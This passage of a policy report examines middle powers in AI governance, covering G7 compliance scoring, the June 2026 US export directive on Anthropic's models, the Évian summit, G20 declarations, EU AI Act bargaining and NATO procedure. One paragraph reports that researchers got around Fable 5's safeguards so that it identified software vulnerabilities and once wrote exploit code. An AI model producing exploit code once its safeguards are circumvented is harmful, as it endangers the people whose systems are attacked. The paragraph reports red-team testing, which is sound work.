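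In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers praised a revised questionnaire and wrote of "significantly broader private sector engagement". They also planned talks with the international network of government institutes that test AI models, to make different ways of assessing risk easier to compare.

It is unclear whether the code has changed how any company behaves, because companies describe their own practices and no inspector checks the answers. The OECD's analysis of the first reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), found the larger technology companies further along than the rest, but there were no earlier reports to compare these with. The big American developers had also promised the White House much the same things in July 2023, three months before the code appeared. The strongest evidence of an effect probably comes from Japanese companies, several of which had published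 little about how they managed AI risks until their own government's project asked them to.

### What the compliance scores measure

The G7 Research Group checks whether members do what they promise. It selects commitments from each summit and follows them until the next one. For each commitment, a member gets +1 if it has done what it promised, 0 if it has made partial progress, and −1 if it has done nothing or acted against the promise. The group averages the scores and converts them into a percentage:

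percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

Suppose five of the G7's eight members, counting the EU, keep a promise, two partly keep it and one does nothing. Their scores add up to 4, the average is 0.5, and compliance is 75 percent. If all eight had only partly kept the promise, compliance would be 50 percent. The G20 Research Group, also in Toronto, uses the same scale.

The group's founder published its figures on AI during the French summit, in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026). The right-hand column below shows them converted back to the original scale.

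| Commitments | Members | Compliance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and quantum technology, all summits | All | 74% | 0.48 |
| AI and quantum technology, all summits | United States | 76% | 0.52 |
| AI, quantum and digital, Kananaskis 2025 | All | 91% | 0.82 |
| AI, quantum and digital, Kananaskis 2025 | United States | 84% | 0.68 |

Kirton takes these figures as proof that the G7 performs well on AI, and notes that Trump was present to agree to the pioneering commitments of 2018 and 2025. In 2018, however, Trump also withdrew his support for the whole communiqué by tweet, hours after leaving Canada. The scores show that governments seldom ignore what they have signed, but not that signing changed what they did, because a government that promises to continue an existing programme scores as well as one that changes course. A vague promise is also easier to keep than a precise one,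 so a chair that waters down a text can expect better compliance with it. And doing great harm to its partners doesn't lower a member's score unless it breaks a commitment.

### Évian: the directive

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defence against cyberattacks. Mythos 5's predecessor, announced in April, had already alarmed governments because it could find and exploit software flaws better than human experts. No European bank had received access to the earlier model, and the EU was asking for access to study the implications, according to Rose, Rinke and colleagues (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI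 models*.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied both inside and outside the United States, including to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

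The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same, and that if recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow flaw became the general standard, it would halt nearly all new releases.

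Allies had no say in the decision and got no exemption from it. Anthropic noted that Britain's government AI institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the order applied to British users as it did to other foreigners.

Speaking in Ireland on his way to the summit, Carney said nobody had done anything wrong over the U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI, but that Canada and others would be wrong to "just accept this" and fail to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He had discussed AI for 45 minutes with President Emmanuel Macron of France on the Friday evening, and he warned that the summit would not end with a "mission accomplished banner".

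### Évian: the talks

G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised wider access to advanced American AI models with the US delegation, mainly with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*. A possible scheme emerged under which "trusted partners" could use these models. One diplomat told Rose and colleagues that the partners might be countries or companies. This left the most important point open, because if Washington approved companies one by one, a G7 government could still have no claim to access.

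As chair, Macron brought the heads of AI companies to lunch with the leaders on the last day. Kirton counts it as only the second formal session with business leaders at a G7 summit, after one on the internet in 2011, which France also hosted. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended, as did those of smaller developers from all the other G7 countries, including Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere, Germany's Black Forest Labs and Japan's Sakana AI. Bitter reads the guest list as a deliberate statement that the other members want AI industries of their own.

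Macron told reporters that he had pleaded forcefully with Trump not to restrict the best models to the United States. He welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He argued that American AI companies would lose value if customers feared losing access overnight, and that France would spend more on its own industry in case cooperation failed. The first argument may have some influence on an administration that wants its companies to dominate world markets. The second was a weak threat in the short run, because neither France nor any other G7 partner had a model that could replace the two models they had lost.

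Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the same request that day in a softer tone. She praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly, and argued that the United States also gained if Europe used the best models, since the two financial systems were connected (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led coalition to set common rules. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei wanted it to control who may use the most powerful models and to coordinate limits on chip exports to China, a field in which Washington already leads a supply-chain coalition called Pax Silica. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum that would set testing standards and give impartial analysis of risks. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told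 Axios that common standards could be a path to "ongoing and continued access" to the top models (*Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). The proposal therefore offered other governments continued access in return for following the standards.

Carney liked the idea. He compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018, and reportedly said that Washington could take the lead (Hemmadi, 2026, *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*). The G20 created the board at its 2009 London summit, under a British chair, to coordinate financial regulators after the banking crisis. The board has no legal power over its members, who agree on standards, apply them through national law and review one another's progress.

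His answer seems at odds with his Davos speech five months earlier, but a rule-bound forum under American leadership may still be better for Canada than American decisions made without a forum, as the previous Friday had shown. The accounts of the closed lunch may be unreliable because they come largely from unnamed sources and from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing the other leaders as willing.

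### Évian: the joint statement

The official result was much smaller. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) is mostly about trade imbalances and the energy crisis caused by the conflict around the Strait of Hormuz. One of its twelve paragraphs deals with AI. There, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, and asked a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate". They did not mention the directive, trusted partners or a standards body. Elsewhere they called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that sentence is about energy.

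Bitter quotes another commitment made at Évian to share data and develop impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. This is closer to what Altman had asked for, but it concerns how to assess models and does not give any government the right to use one.

Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported the economic statement. Brazil and India attended parts of the summit but are not listed among the partner countries that supported it. On the day of the lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI organisation open to every country, so governments outside the G7 had a competing offer.

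### How access came back

At the end of the summit, Macron said he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He was right about the timing. On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a letter allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the export controls, which had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

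There is little sign that the G7 got the controls lifted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the outcome to two weeks of work with the US government and partners such as Amazon. The company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the US government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for research. It made no comparable promises to France, Canada or the EU. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American, and Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign organisations with the US government when the controls ended. In Évian, the phrase "trusted partners" had been a popular way to include allies, but two weeks later the US government applied it first to American companies.

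Pressure from allies may still have made a quick settlement more attractive. Nobody outside the administration can tell how much, and Anthropic's customers and investors were also pressing for one. The wider problem remained. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described an "ad hoc regulatory environment", and OpenAI had just released its newest model to only a small set of approved customers.

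Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the outcome as a Western alliance divided into ranks, in which Washington decides which ally may use which model and for what. That seems a fair description of June 2026, but the ranks were not fixed. A single order had moved all the allies to the lowest rank overnight, and another moved them back.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the companies' proposal could become something stronger if governments and civil society joined the process and the standards had force. Its model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 at a summit in Paris to fight money laundering. The task force publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks around the world then treat business with those countries as risky. (Brookings also credits the G7 with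 creating the Basel Committee on banking after 2008, but central bankers had founded that committee in 1974.)

The precedent shows that a G7 chaired by a middle power can create an institution with real power. But the task force had American support and relied on the threat of exclusion from a financial system centred on the dollar. The nearest equivalents for AI are exclusion from a large market, which the EU could threaten, and exclusion from the best models, which only the United States can currently impose. An enforceable standard would need at least one of these threats, and an American-led body would presumably be reluctant to use either against American companies.

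### Johannesburg: a declaration without the United States

South Africa used its 2025 G20 presidency to shift discussion of AI towards what poorer countries needed to benefit from it, and set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. The United States told South Africa that it would accept only a statement in the chair's own name if there was no American agreement, and then boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November. South Africa put a full leaders' declaration to the meeting anyway, on the opening day instead of the last. Argentina, a close ally of Trump's, said that it could not endorse the text, but the chair announced that the declaration had passed.

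This was possible because the G20 has no charter and follows its consensus rule only by custom. No court or secretariat could rule that an absent member had blocked consensus. In NATO, an American objection would have stopped the text.

G20 leaders agreed that AI should be "human-centered" and "development-oriented", according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. They called for trustworthy data governance, public digital infrastructure and help for countries with few AI skills, and they drew on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and on UN resolutions. In the article, Konstantinos Komaitis treats this as a diplomatic victory for South Africa, India, Brazil and Indonesia, and expects it to last. He argues that rules tend to persist once institutions have adopted them, so if the United States stays out now, it may have to accept other countries' rules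 later.

That argument has some precedent, since American companies follow EU data protection law in Europe even though the United States had no vote on it. But they follow it because it carries heavy fines, and a G20 declaration carries none. Komaitis concedes that such declarations are often aspirational. His forecast would be more convincing if the signatories had begun to write the Johannesburg wording into their laws or public contracts.

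The American absence matters more for some subjects than for others. Governments can build digital infrastructure, train officials and set rules for public data without asking Washington. Adopting the declaration was a success for South Africa as chair, and China, India and the EU all backed it. On these subjects, South Africa and its partners lost little by going ahead without the United States, and they avoided the cuts that American negotiators would have demanded.

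A G20 declaration adopted without the United States would mean much less if it covered the most capable models. American companies build most of these, so a declaration on testing them or sharing access would leave out the government with the most direct power over their developers. In the terms of the earlier bargaining example, the coalition's share of the activity would be too small. The Hiroshima code partly avoids this problem because it is addressed to companies, so an American developer can report to the OECD regardless of its government's view of the G7. That works only while the companies are willing, and their government can quickly overrule them, as Évian showed.

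### The Miami agenda

The United States will host the G20's leaders at Doral, near Miami, in mid-December 2026. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), produced with the G20 Research Group, lists three themes: growth through lighter regulation and fair trade, affordable energy, and innovation through technology. The third includes support for "super intelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A year earlier, the G20's main AI question was how poorer countries could share in the benefits. The United States has kept a phrase about innovation that "benefits everyone", but it emphasizes building more powerful systems.

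By the summer, diplomats were complaining that little of the agenda was left. Igor Patrick (2026) of the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reporting that Washington had stripped the programme of much of its substance and saw the summit largely as an occasion for Trump to meet President Xi Jinping. If so, the other eighteen or so participants would be onlookers at a negotiation between the two AI superpowers. In Germany, Brozus (2026) calls the American G20 presidency "disruptive" in *Finale in Miami*.

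The guest list supports the same conclusion. Menéndez, in *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*, reported in November that South Africa was still excluded. On 3 December Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026), in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*, reported that the heads of several international organisations had not been invited either. Their exclusion may matter as much to South Africa's AI work as South Africa's own. The Johannesburg text relied on UN and UNESCO documents, and a middle power that no longer holds the chair needs an organisation with staff to continue its project, as Japan had with the OECD.

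Britain is due to chair the G20 in 2027 and South Korea in 2028, so middle powers will soon have another chance to set the group's agenda. Japan, Italy, Canada and France have chaired the G7 in turn since 2023, and each has continued the Hiroshima process, but the United States takes over in 2027. An uninterested chair could leave the process out of its programme, though the OECD could still collect and publish the companies' reports.

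## How do France, Germany and other member states steer the EU's position on AI?

EU governments can turn an agreement on AI into law, which no G7 or G20 presidency can do, and no single government can block such a law. In 2023 France and Germany tried to keep binding rules for the most powerful models out of the AI Act and mostly failed, but in 2026 they helped postpone other parts of it. The Act excludes military AI, as member governments wanted, and any one of the 27 can block a common EU position on that subject.

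### Two ways of deciding

The AI Act is a market law, meaning it sets conditions for selling and using AI systems in the EU. The Commission proposes such laws, and both the Council and the directly elected European Parliament must approve them. Negotiators for the three institutions bargain over the final text in closed meetings called trilogues, where the government holding the Council presidency speaks for all 27 member states.

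The Council decides on single-market law by qualified majority. At least 15 of the 27 governments must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. About 80 percent of EU laws pass this way, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*.

EU decisions on foreign and defence policy normally require unanimity. The EU treaty softens this rule by allowing "constructive abstention", in which a government declares that it will not apply a decision but accepts that the decision commits the EU. Austria, Ireland and Malta did this in 2022, when the EU began paying for weapons for Ukraine. Any government can still block a decision by voting no, and a decision also fails if the governments abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the members and represent at least a third of the EU's population.

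In May 2026 the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, proposed qualified majority voting on key foreign policy questions and said that 12 countries supported the change (Statement, *Germany Calls for End to EU Unanimity Rule*, 2026). He was reacting to Hungary, which under Viktor Orbán had long held up aid to Ukraine. But the change would need every government's consent.

Who speaks for the EU abroad also depends on the subject. The Commission speaks on market law. The High Representative, currently Kaja Kallas, speaks on foreign and security policy, or the president of the European Council does when leaders meet. Some subjects involve both trade and security, such as whether to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition. France opposed joining.

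The EU can speak at the UN General Assembly and submit proposals its members have agreed, but it has no vote, so its 27 member governments vote separately in the Assembly's First Committee. The EU is also only an observer in the CCW, where Russia has tried to limit its speaking rights, and it has no seat in NATO.

### The arithmetic of blocking

A group of governments can block a market law if it has 13 members, which leaves only 14 governments in favour, or if it has at least four members that together represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (Council of the EU, 2025) gives the 2026 population shares as 18.47 percent for Germany, 15.18 for France and 13.19 for Italy. Together they have 46.84 percent, which is well above the threshold, but they still need a fourth government to block a law. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain that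 the four-government rule is meant to limit the power of a few large states to stop proposals.

| Governments voting against or abstaining | Number | Share of population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 46.84% | No |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 4 | 46.97% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Denmark, Malta | 4 | 35.10% | Yes |
| Italy, Spain, Poland, Romania | 4 | 36.55% | Yes |
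| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 4 | 31.61% | No |
| The 13 smallest members | 13 | 9.57% | Yes |

Passing a law is much harder than blocking one. Germany, France and Italy would need 12 more governments with another 18.16 percent of the EU's population, and then a majority in the European Parliament. A group too small to block a law can still get concessions. Once it has 55 percent of what blocking requires, it can ask the Council to postpone the decision and look for a solution, according to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*. France and Germany meet that condition by themselves.

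### The 2023 paper on foundation models

A foundation model is a large AI model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that other companies can build many different products on. The Commission designed the AI Act in 2021 mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT's release, Parliament wanted rules for the models too. By autumn 2023, Parliament and Spain, which held the Council presidency, favoured stricter rules for "high-impact" models. Developers would have had to test these models for weaknesses before release and let outsiders audit them afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

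On 10 November, France and Germany said they wanted this approach withdrawn, and Parliament's negotiators ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said he left the room thinking the chance of a deal was "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

Eight days later France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical information about their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses, and would face penalties only after repeated breaches. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the code was to follow the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process. All three governments had endorsed those principles less than three weeks earlier and now wanted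 to use them in place of a law.

France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which both developed foundation models, had been lobbying their governments, according to sources cited by the Reuters journalist Foo. Briganti (2024) reported that France also feared missing out on the new technology, as Europe had with the internet and social media. According to The Decoder, the three governments also objected to an earlier idea for a code that would bind only the largest, mostly American developers, because they worried that customers would then trust smaller European developers less.

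Their main argument was that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology. That is reasonable for a model that helps to sort job applications, since the harm depends on the employer. It is less convincing for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because every product built on the model may give its users that ability. This kind of risk alarmed governments in 2026, when they responded to Anthropic's Mythos models.

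The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that kept binding rules. All developers of general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models, have transparency duties, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier ones. The Act initially puts a model in that group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). This is a tenth of the Californian threshold for a frontier developer. Companies with systemic-risk models must notify the Commission and take steps to make those models safe and secure. The Act gives the three governments' code of conduct a smaller role, as a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the law.

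The governments still had to approve the deal. In January 2024 Germany, France, Italy and Austria all had doubts, and together they could have blocked it. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, dropped his opposition on 30 January. His spokesman said Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not cover AI in medical devices, according to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*. France, Italy and Austria had only about 30 percent of the EU's population, too little to block the deal even with Slovakia, which also had concerns. On 2 February all 27 governments approved the Act.

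France's finance ministry said it had supported the text "because we have been heard". Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France had secured regular updates of the 10^25 threshold and a passage on protecting business secrets. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) instead describes France as backing down on the threshold, which it considered too low, and on copyright transparency. Open Future's account seems more accurate, because the definition of systemic risk did not change. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which weakened the claim that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies.

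Joint proposals from France and Germany tend to succeed when the two start far apart, because the proposal is then already a compromise. In 2023 they started on the same side, so their paper was an opening demand, and the European Parliament, which had an equal say, had no reason to treat it as a compromise.

### The Digital Omnibus

France and Germany did better in 2025 and 2026, when they asked to delay the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that marks exams or assesses loan applications. These duties were to start in August 2026. Sweden and Czechia had argued for months that this was too soon, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. Germany then called for a pause, and France publicly joined it at a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, where both governments proposed a 12-month delay.

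Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, said in Berlin that uncertainty about the AI Act was slowing European companies while the United States and China were ahead. Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, preferred to build products first and then look closely at how they work (Armangau and Genovese (2025), in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*).

The next day the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It had been preparing them for months, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late. Some delay would probably have come even without the Berlin summit, but Franco-German support made a quick majority in the Council more likely.

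Other governments changed the details. The Commission had wanted to link the starting date to the progress of the standards. Denmark and Ireland backed fixed dates in written comments (Council of the EU, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026), and the final law has them. Spain proposed a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, but Finland opposed adding prohibitions because the package might then miss the August deadline. The final law contains a ban of this kind, which also covers child sexual abuse material and applies from 2 December 2026. Spain thus influenced the text more clearly than many larger governments did, although Parliament's negotiators also welcomed the ban.

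Germany wanted more than a delay. Its main demand was to exempt industrial AI from what Chancellor Friedrich Merz called a "regulatory straightjacket", as quoted in Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The exemption would have helped companies such as Siemens and Bosch, and the centre-right group in Parliament supported it. According to Heise's *Blockade in Brussels*, disagreement over the exemption was a main reason talks failed in late April after 12 hours.

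The negotiators reached a compromise on 7 May. Machinery now has to meet only the EU's machinery rules, to which the Commission can add requirements for AI. Medical devices and toys did not get the same exemption, as Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* points out. Germany had hoped for more but decided to approve the result, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The Council adopted the law on 29 June, five weeks before the old deadline.

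| AI Act duties | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, for example in hiring or policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In 2023 France and Germany argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI and leave the models to a code of conduct. In 2025 they asked for a delay to the rules on uses. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

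### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, applies whether a public authority or a private contractor does the work. Targeting software that a company sells to an army is therefore exempt, but the Act applies if the company sells the same software for a civilian purpose.

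The Commission's original proposal already excluded purely military systems, as ECNL (2022), a European non-profit law centre, noted. The larger dispute was over national security. In November 2022 France's ambassador told the other governments that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes obtained by Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. France wanted an exemption for any authority acting on national security grounds, including when it watches public spaces.

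Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position. Together with France, they have 42.75 percent of the EU's population on 2026 figures, enough to block the law. France probably won on national security because these eight partners could help it stop the law from passing without the exemption, and lost on foundation models because the group that doubted those rules broke up once Germany left. A source in Parliament called the dispute over national security one of the toughest and said "we lost it".

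Courts may still narrow the AI Act's national security exclusion. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou of the University of Amsterdam told Maggiore and colleagues that the EU's highest court had ruled in 2020 and 2022 that private companies remain subject to EU law when they help with national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that it is hard to separate national security from ordinary public security. These doubts mostly concern surveillance and do not affect the exclusion of weapons.

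EU lawmakers justified the military exclusion in a recital, an explanatory paragraph attached to the law. They argued that national security remains each government's responsibility under the EU treaty, and that public international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. But no international treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. EU diplomats who want one cannot cite a rule that European arms makers already follow, whereas in data protection talks they can cite rules that European companies follow.

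EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) warned that the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, was considering the same exclusion for its own AI treaty. That treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, leaves out national defence.

A 2021 EU regulation bars the European Defence Fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control over the choice of target and the attack. The rule does not stop governments from developing such weapons with their own money.

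### Do EU rules spread through market access?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through trade. The EU sets a strict rule for anyone who sells to its 450 million people, and foreign companies comply to keep their customers there. If making one version of a product costs less than making two, they follow the rule everywhere. Their home governments may then copy the rule, since exporters already comply with it.

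For AI, the dispute is mainly about whether making a separate version for Europe costs more than selling one version everywhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that data protection law forced companies to rebuild their systems, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would be too expensive. Each may be right about a different part of the AI Act. A company can easily limit risk assessments for a hiring tool to Europe, but a safeguard trained into a large model usually reaches users in Brazil and Kenya too.

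Events since 2025 give Iradukunda some support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code of practice in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Several signatories already had their own safety policies, so it is hard to say how much the code changed. Some legislatures have also used similar ideas. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk one.

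There is only weak evidence that other governments have copied the EU's duties on models, although the term "general-purpose AI" seems to have spread further than those duties. Schwab and colleagues trace the legal concept to the AI Act, but three-quarters of the binding instruments in the twenty jurisdictions they studied do not define it. Definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategies, where they have little legal effect.

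*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examines 327 documents from the G20, the African Union and the Asia-Pacific groups ASEAN and APEC. It finds that these bodies were building their own approaches to problems such as informal work and farming, without adopting a European or American model. The documents show that many governments had priorities that the EU's AI Act does not address. They end in 2024, before most of the Act applied, so they cannot show how governments responded to it in practice.

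The Omnibus has probably weakened the EU's example, since South Korea's duties took effect almost two years before the comparable European ones will. The EU can use market access to set conditions for companies that want to sell there, but it cannot make a foreign government allow the sale, as the American order against Anthropic showed in June 2026. It has even less influence on weapons, because the Act excludes them and the buyers are governments.

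### Military AI at the UN

At the UN, the EU's members agree on general principles but disagree about what kind of agreement to seek. In EU statements on autonomous weapons, all 27 say that humans must make decisions about using lethal force, keep control of the weapons and remain accountable. These statements don't settle whether states need a new treaty or what it should prohibit.

Among EU member states, Austria has gone furthest in seeking international rules on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing negotiations on a binding treaty, and it later sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject. France and Germany had suggested a non-binding political declaration in 2017. In 2022 they joined Finland, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Norway in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate other autonomous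 weapons. Poland took a third position in 2023, joining the United States and several other American allies in submitting draft articles based on existing humanitarian law.

The division also appeared in November 2025, when Poland abstained on a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, while most EU members supported it. Poland's caution is not surprising, since it borders Russia and was about to leave the landmine treaty. Austria, by contrast, is outside NATO and has no border with Russia.

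A common position shows other countries that states as different as Austria and Poland accept the same minimum, and it gives small members without disarmament experts in Geneva a text to support. Members also find it harder to abandon human control later, because they would contradict their own statement. But because all the governments must agree, they can include little about a treaty in the text, and their diplomats negotiate with one another during time they could use to persuade India or Brazil.

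Members can reduce that drawback by speaking for themselves after the EU has spoken, and several regularly do. Austria can then ask for a treaty without waiting for Poland to agree. But other delegations hear the disagreement, and a state that opposes a treaty can point out that the EU has not asked for one either.

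## What influence do middle powers have over military AI inside NATO?

Any NATO member can stop an alliance text on AI, but there is no public record of one doing so. Much of the wording of NATO's AI principles comes from the United States, as does the main AI system in NATO's military headquarters. Middle powers have had more visible influence over what their own forces buy and where NATO tests new equipment.

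### How NATO decides

NATO makes every decision by consensus, without a vote, both in the North Atlantic Council, its main political body, and in all the committees below it (NATO, 2023). The secretary general chairs the Council, and members of the international staff chair most committees. A middle power therefore never gets a year as chair, which Japan used so well in the G7. It can propose a draft, but more often the staff write one, and diplomats and military experts from the member states argue over it in committee.

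When a draft seems close to agreement, the chair often circulates it under the silence procedure, which means it passes unless a member objects by a set deadline. An objection, known as "breaking silence", sends the draft back for more talks. The secretary general can try to persuade the objecting member but cannot overrule it.

NATO's decision-making procedure makes it easier for a doubtful government to give way. During the Kosovo conflict, Greece was plainly uncomfortable about going to war with Serbia but chose not to object, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*. In a formal vote, it would have had to support the war openly or stop it. *To Protect the Pledge*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, describes this as a way of saving face.

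It also hides who changed what, because NATO does not usually identify the government that broke silence, although diplomats sometimes leak the name. Leaders rarely negotiate much at the summit. Ambassadors had approved the declaration for the July 2026 Ankara summit by the week before, according to Al Arabiya's *NATO allies confirm ‘ironclad commitment’ to collective defense in summit declaration* (2026).

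### The price of letting in Finland and Sweden

The best-documented holdouts in recent NATO history were over new members. Finland and Sweden applied together on 18 May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. All existing members must agree to invite a new one, and each must then ratify its accession. Türkiye held up the process at both stages.

Türkiye first refused to let accession talks with Finland and Sweden begin, accusing both countries, especially Sweden, of sheltering Kurdish militants. At the Madrid summit in June, Finland and Sweden signed a memorandum with Türkiye, promising not to support a Kurdish militia in Syria, to consider Turkish extradition requests quickly and to ease arms exports. Türkiye then agreed to the invitation but could still block membership by withholding ratification. By October, 28 of the 30 members had ratified, leaving only Türkiye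 and Hungary.

Türkiye then treated the two applicants separately. It ratified Finland's membership in March 2023, and Finland joined in April. Sweden outlawed taking part in a terrorist organisation, and in July promised to support Türkiye's bid to join the EU. NATO agreed to appoint a coordinator for counter-terrorism. Türkiye's parliament ratified Sweden's membership in January 2024. Besides American approval to buy F-16 aircraft, Türkiye got Canada to lift restrictions on exporting parts for Turkish drones, including camera systems.

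Türkiye did not get everything it asked for. Sweden's supreme court blocked the extradition of a journalist whom President Erdoğan had publicly named, and the bargain did not return Türkiye to the F-35 fighter programme, from which the United States had expelled it in 2019. Türkiye had requested the F-16s in 2021, before Sweden applied to join NATO, but members of the US Congress withheld their approval until Türkiye ratified Sweden's membership. Holding out may therefore have delayed the aircraft as well as helped to secure them.

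Hungary, under Viktor Orbán, never made a clear list of demands. It complained about Swedish criticism of its democracy and was the last member to ratify Sweden's NATO accession, in February 2024, after promising not to be. Three days earlier, it had agreed to buy four more Swedish Gripen fighters, and Orbán said that their maker, Saab, would open an AI research centre in Hungary. Hungary had to pay for the aircraft. It also angered American senators of both parties, who had travelled to Budapest and found no minister willing to meet them.

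Sweden waited almost 22 months in all. Britain had given both applicants security assurances before they applied. This made the delay less dangerous for them and so probably reduced the concessions a holdout could demand.

A member that opposes a NATO plan can also ask for an exemption. In June 2024, Hungary agreed not to block NATO's plan to coordinate military aid to Ukraine in exchange for not having to take part or pay. A member that disliked a common AI project could seek the same arrangement, which would spare it the cost without changing the project for anyone else.

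### Where the AI principles came from

NATO defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. The published summary contains six "principles of responsible use", which apply to any AI that the alliance or its members develop or consider deploying. The US Defense Department had adopted its own five principles in February 2020, and comparing the two texts gives the clearest public evidence of who influenced NATO's wording.

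| Subject | US Defense Department, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | No separate principle | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law |
| Responsibility | Staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | The same phrase, plus "clear human responsibility" |
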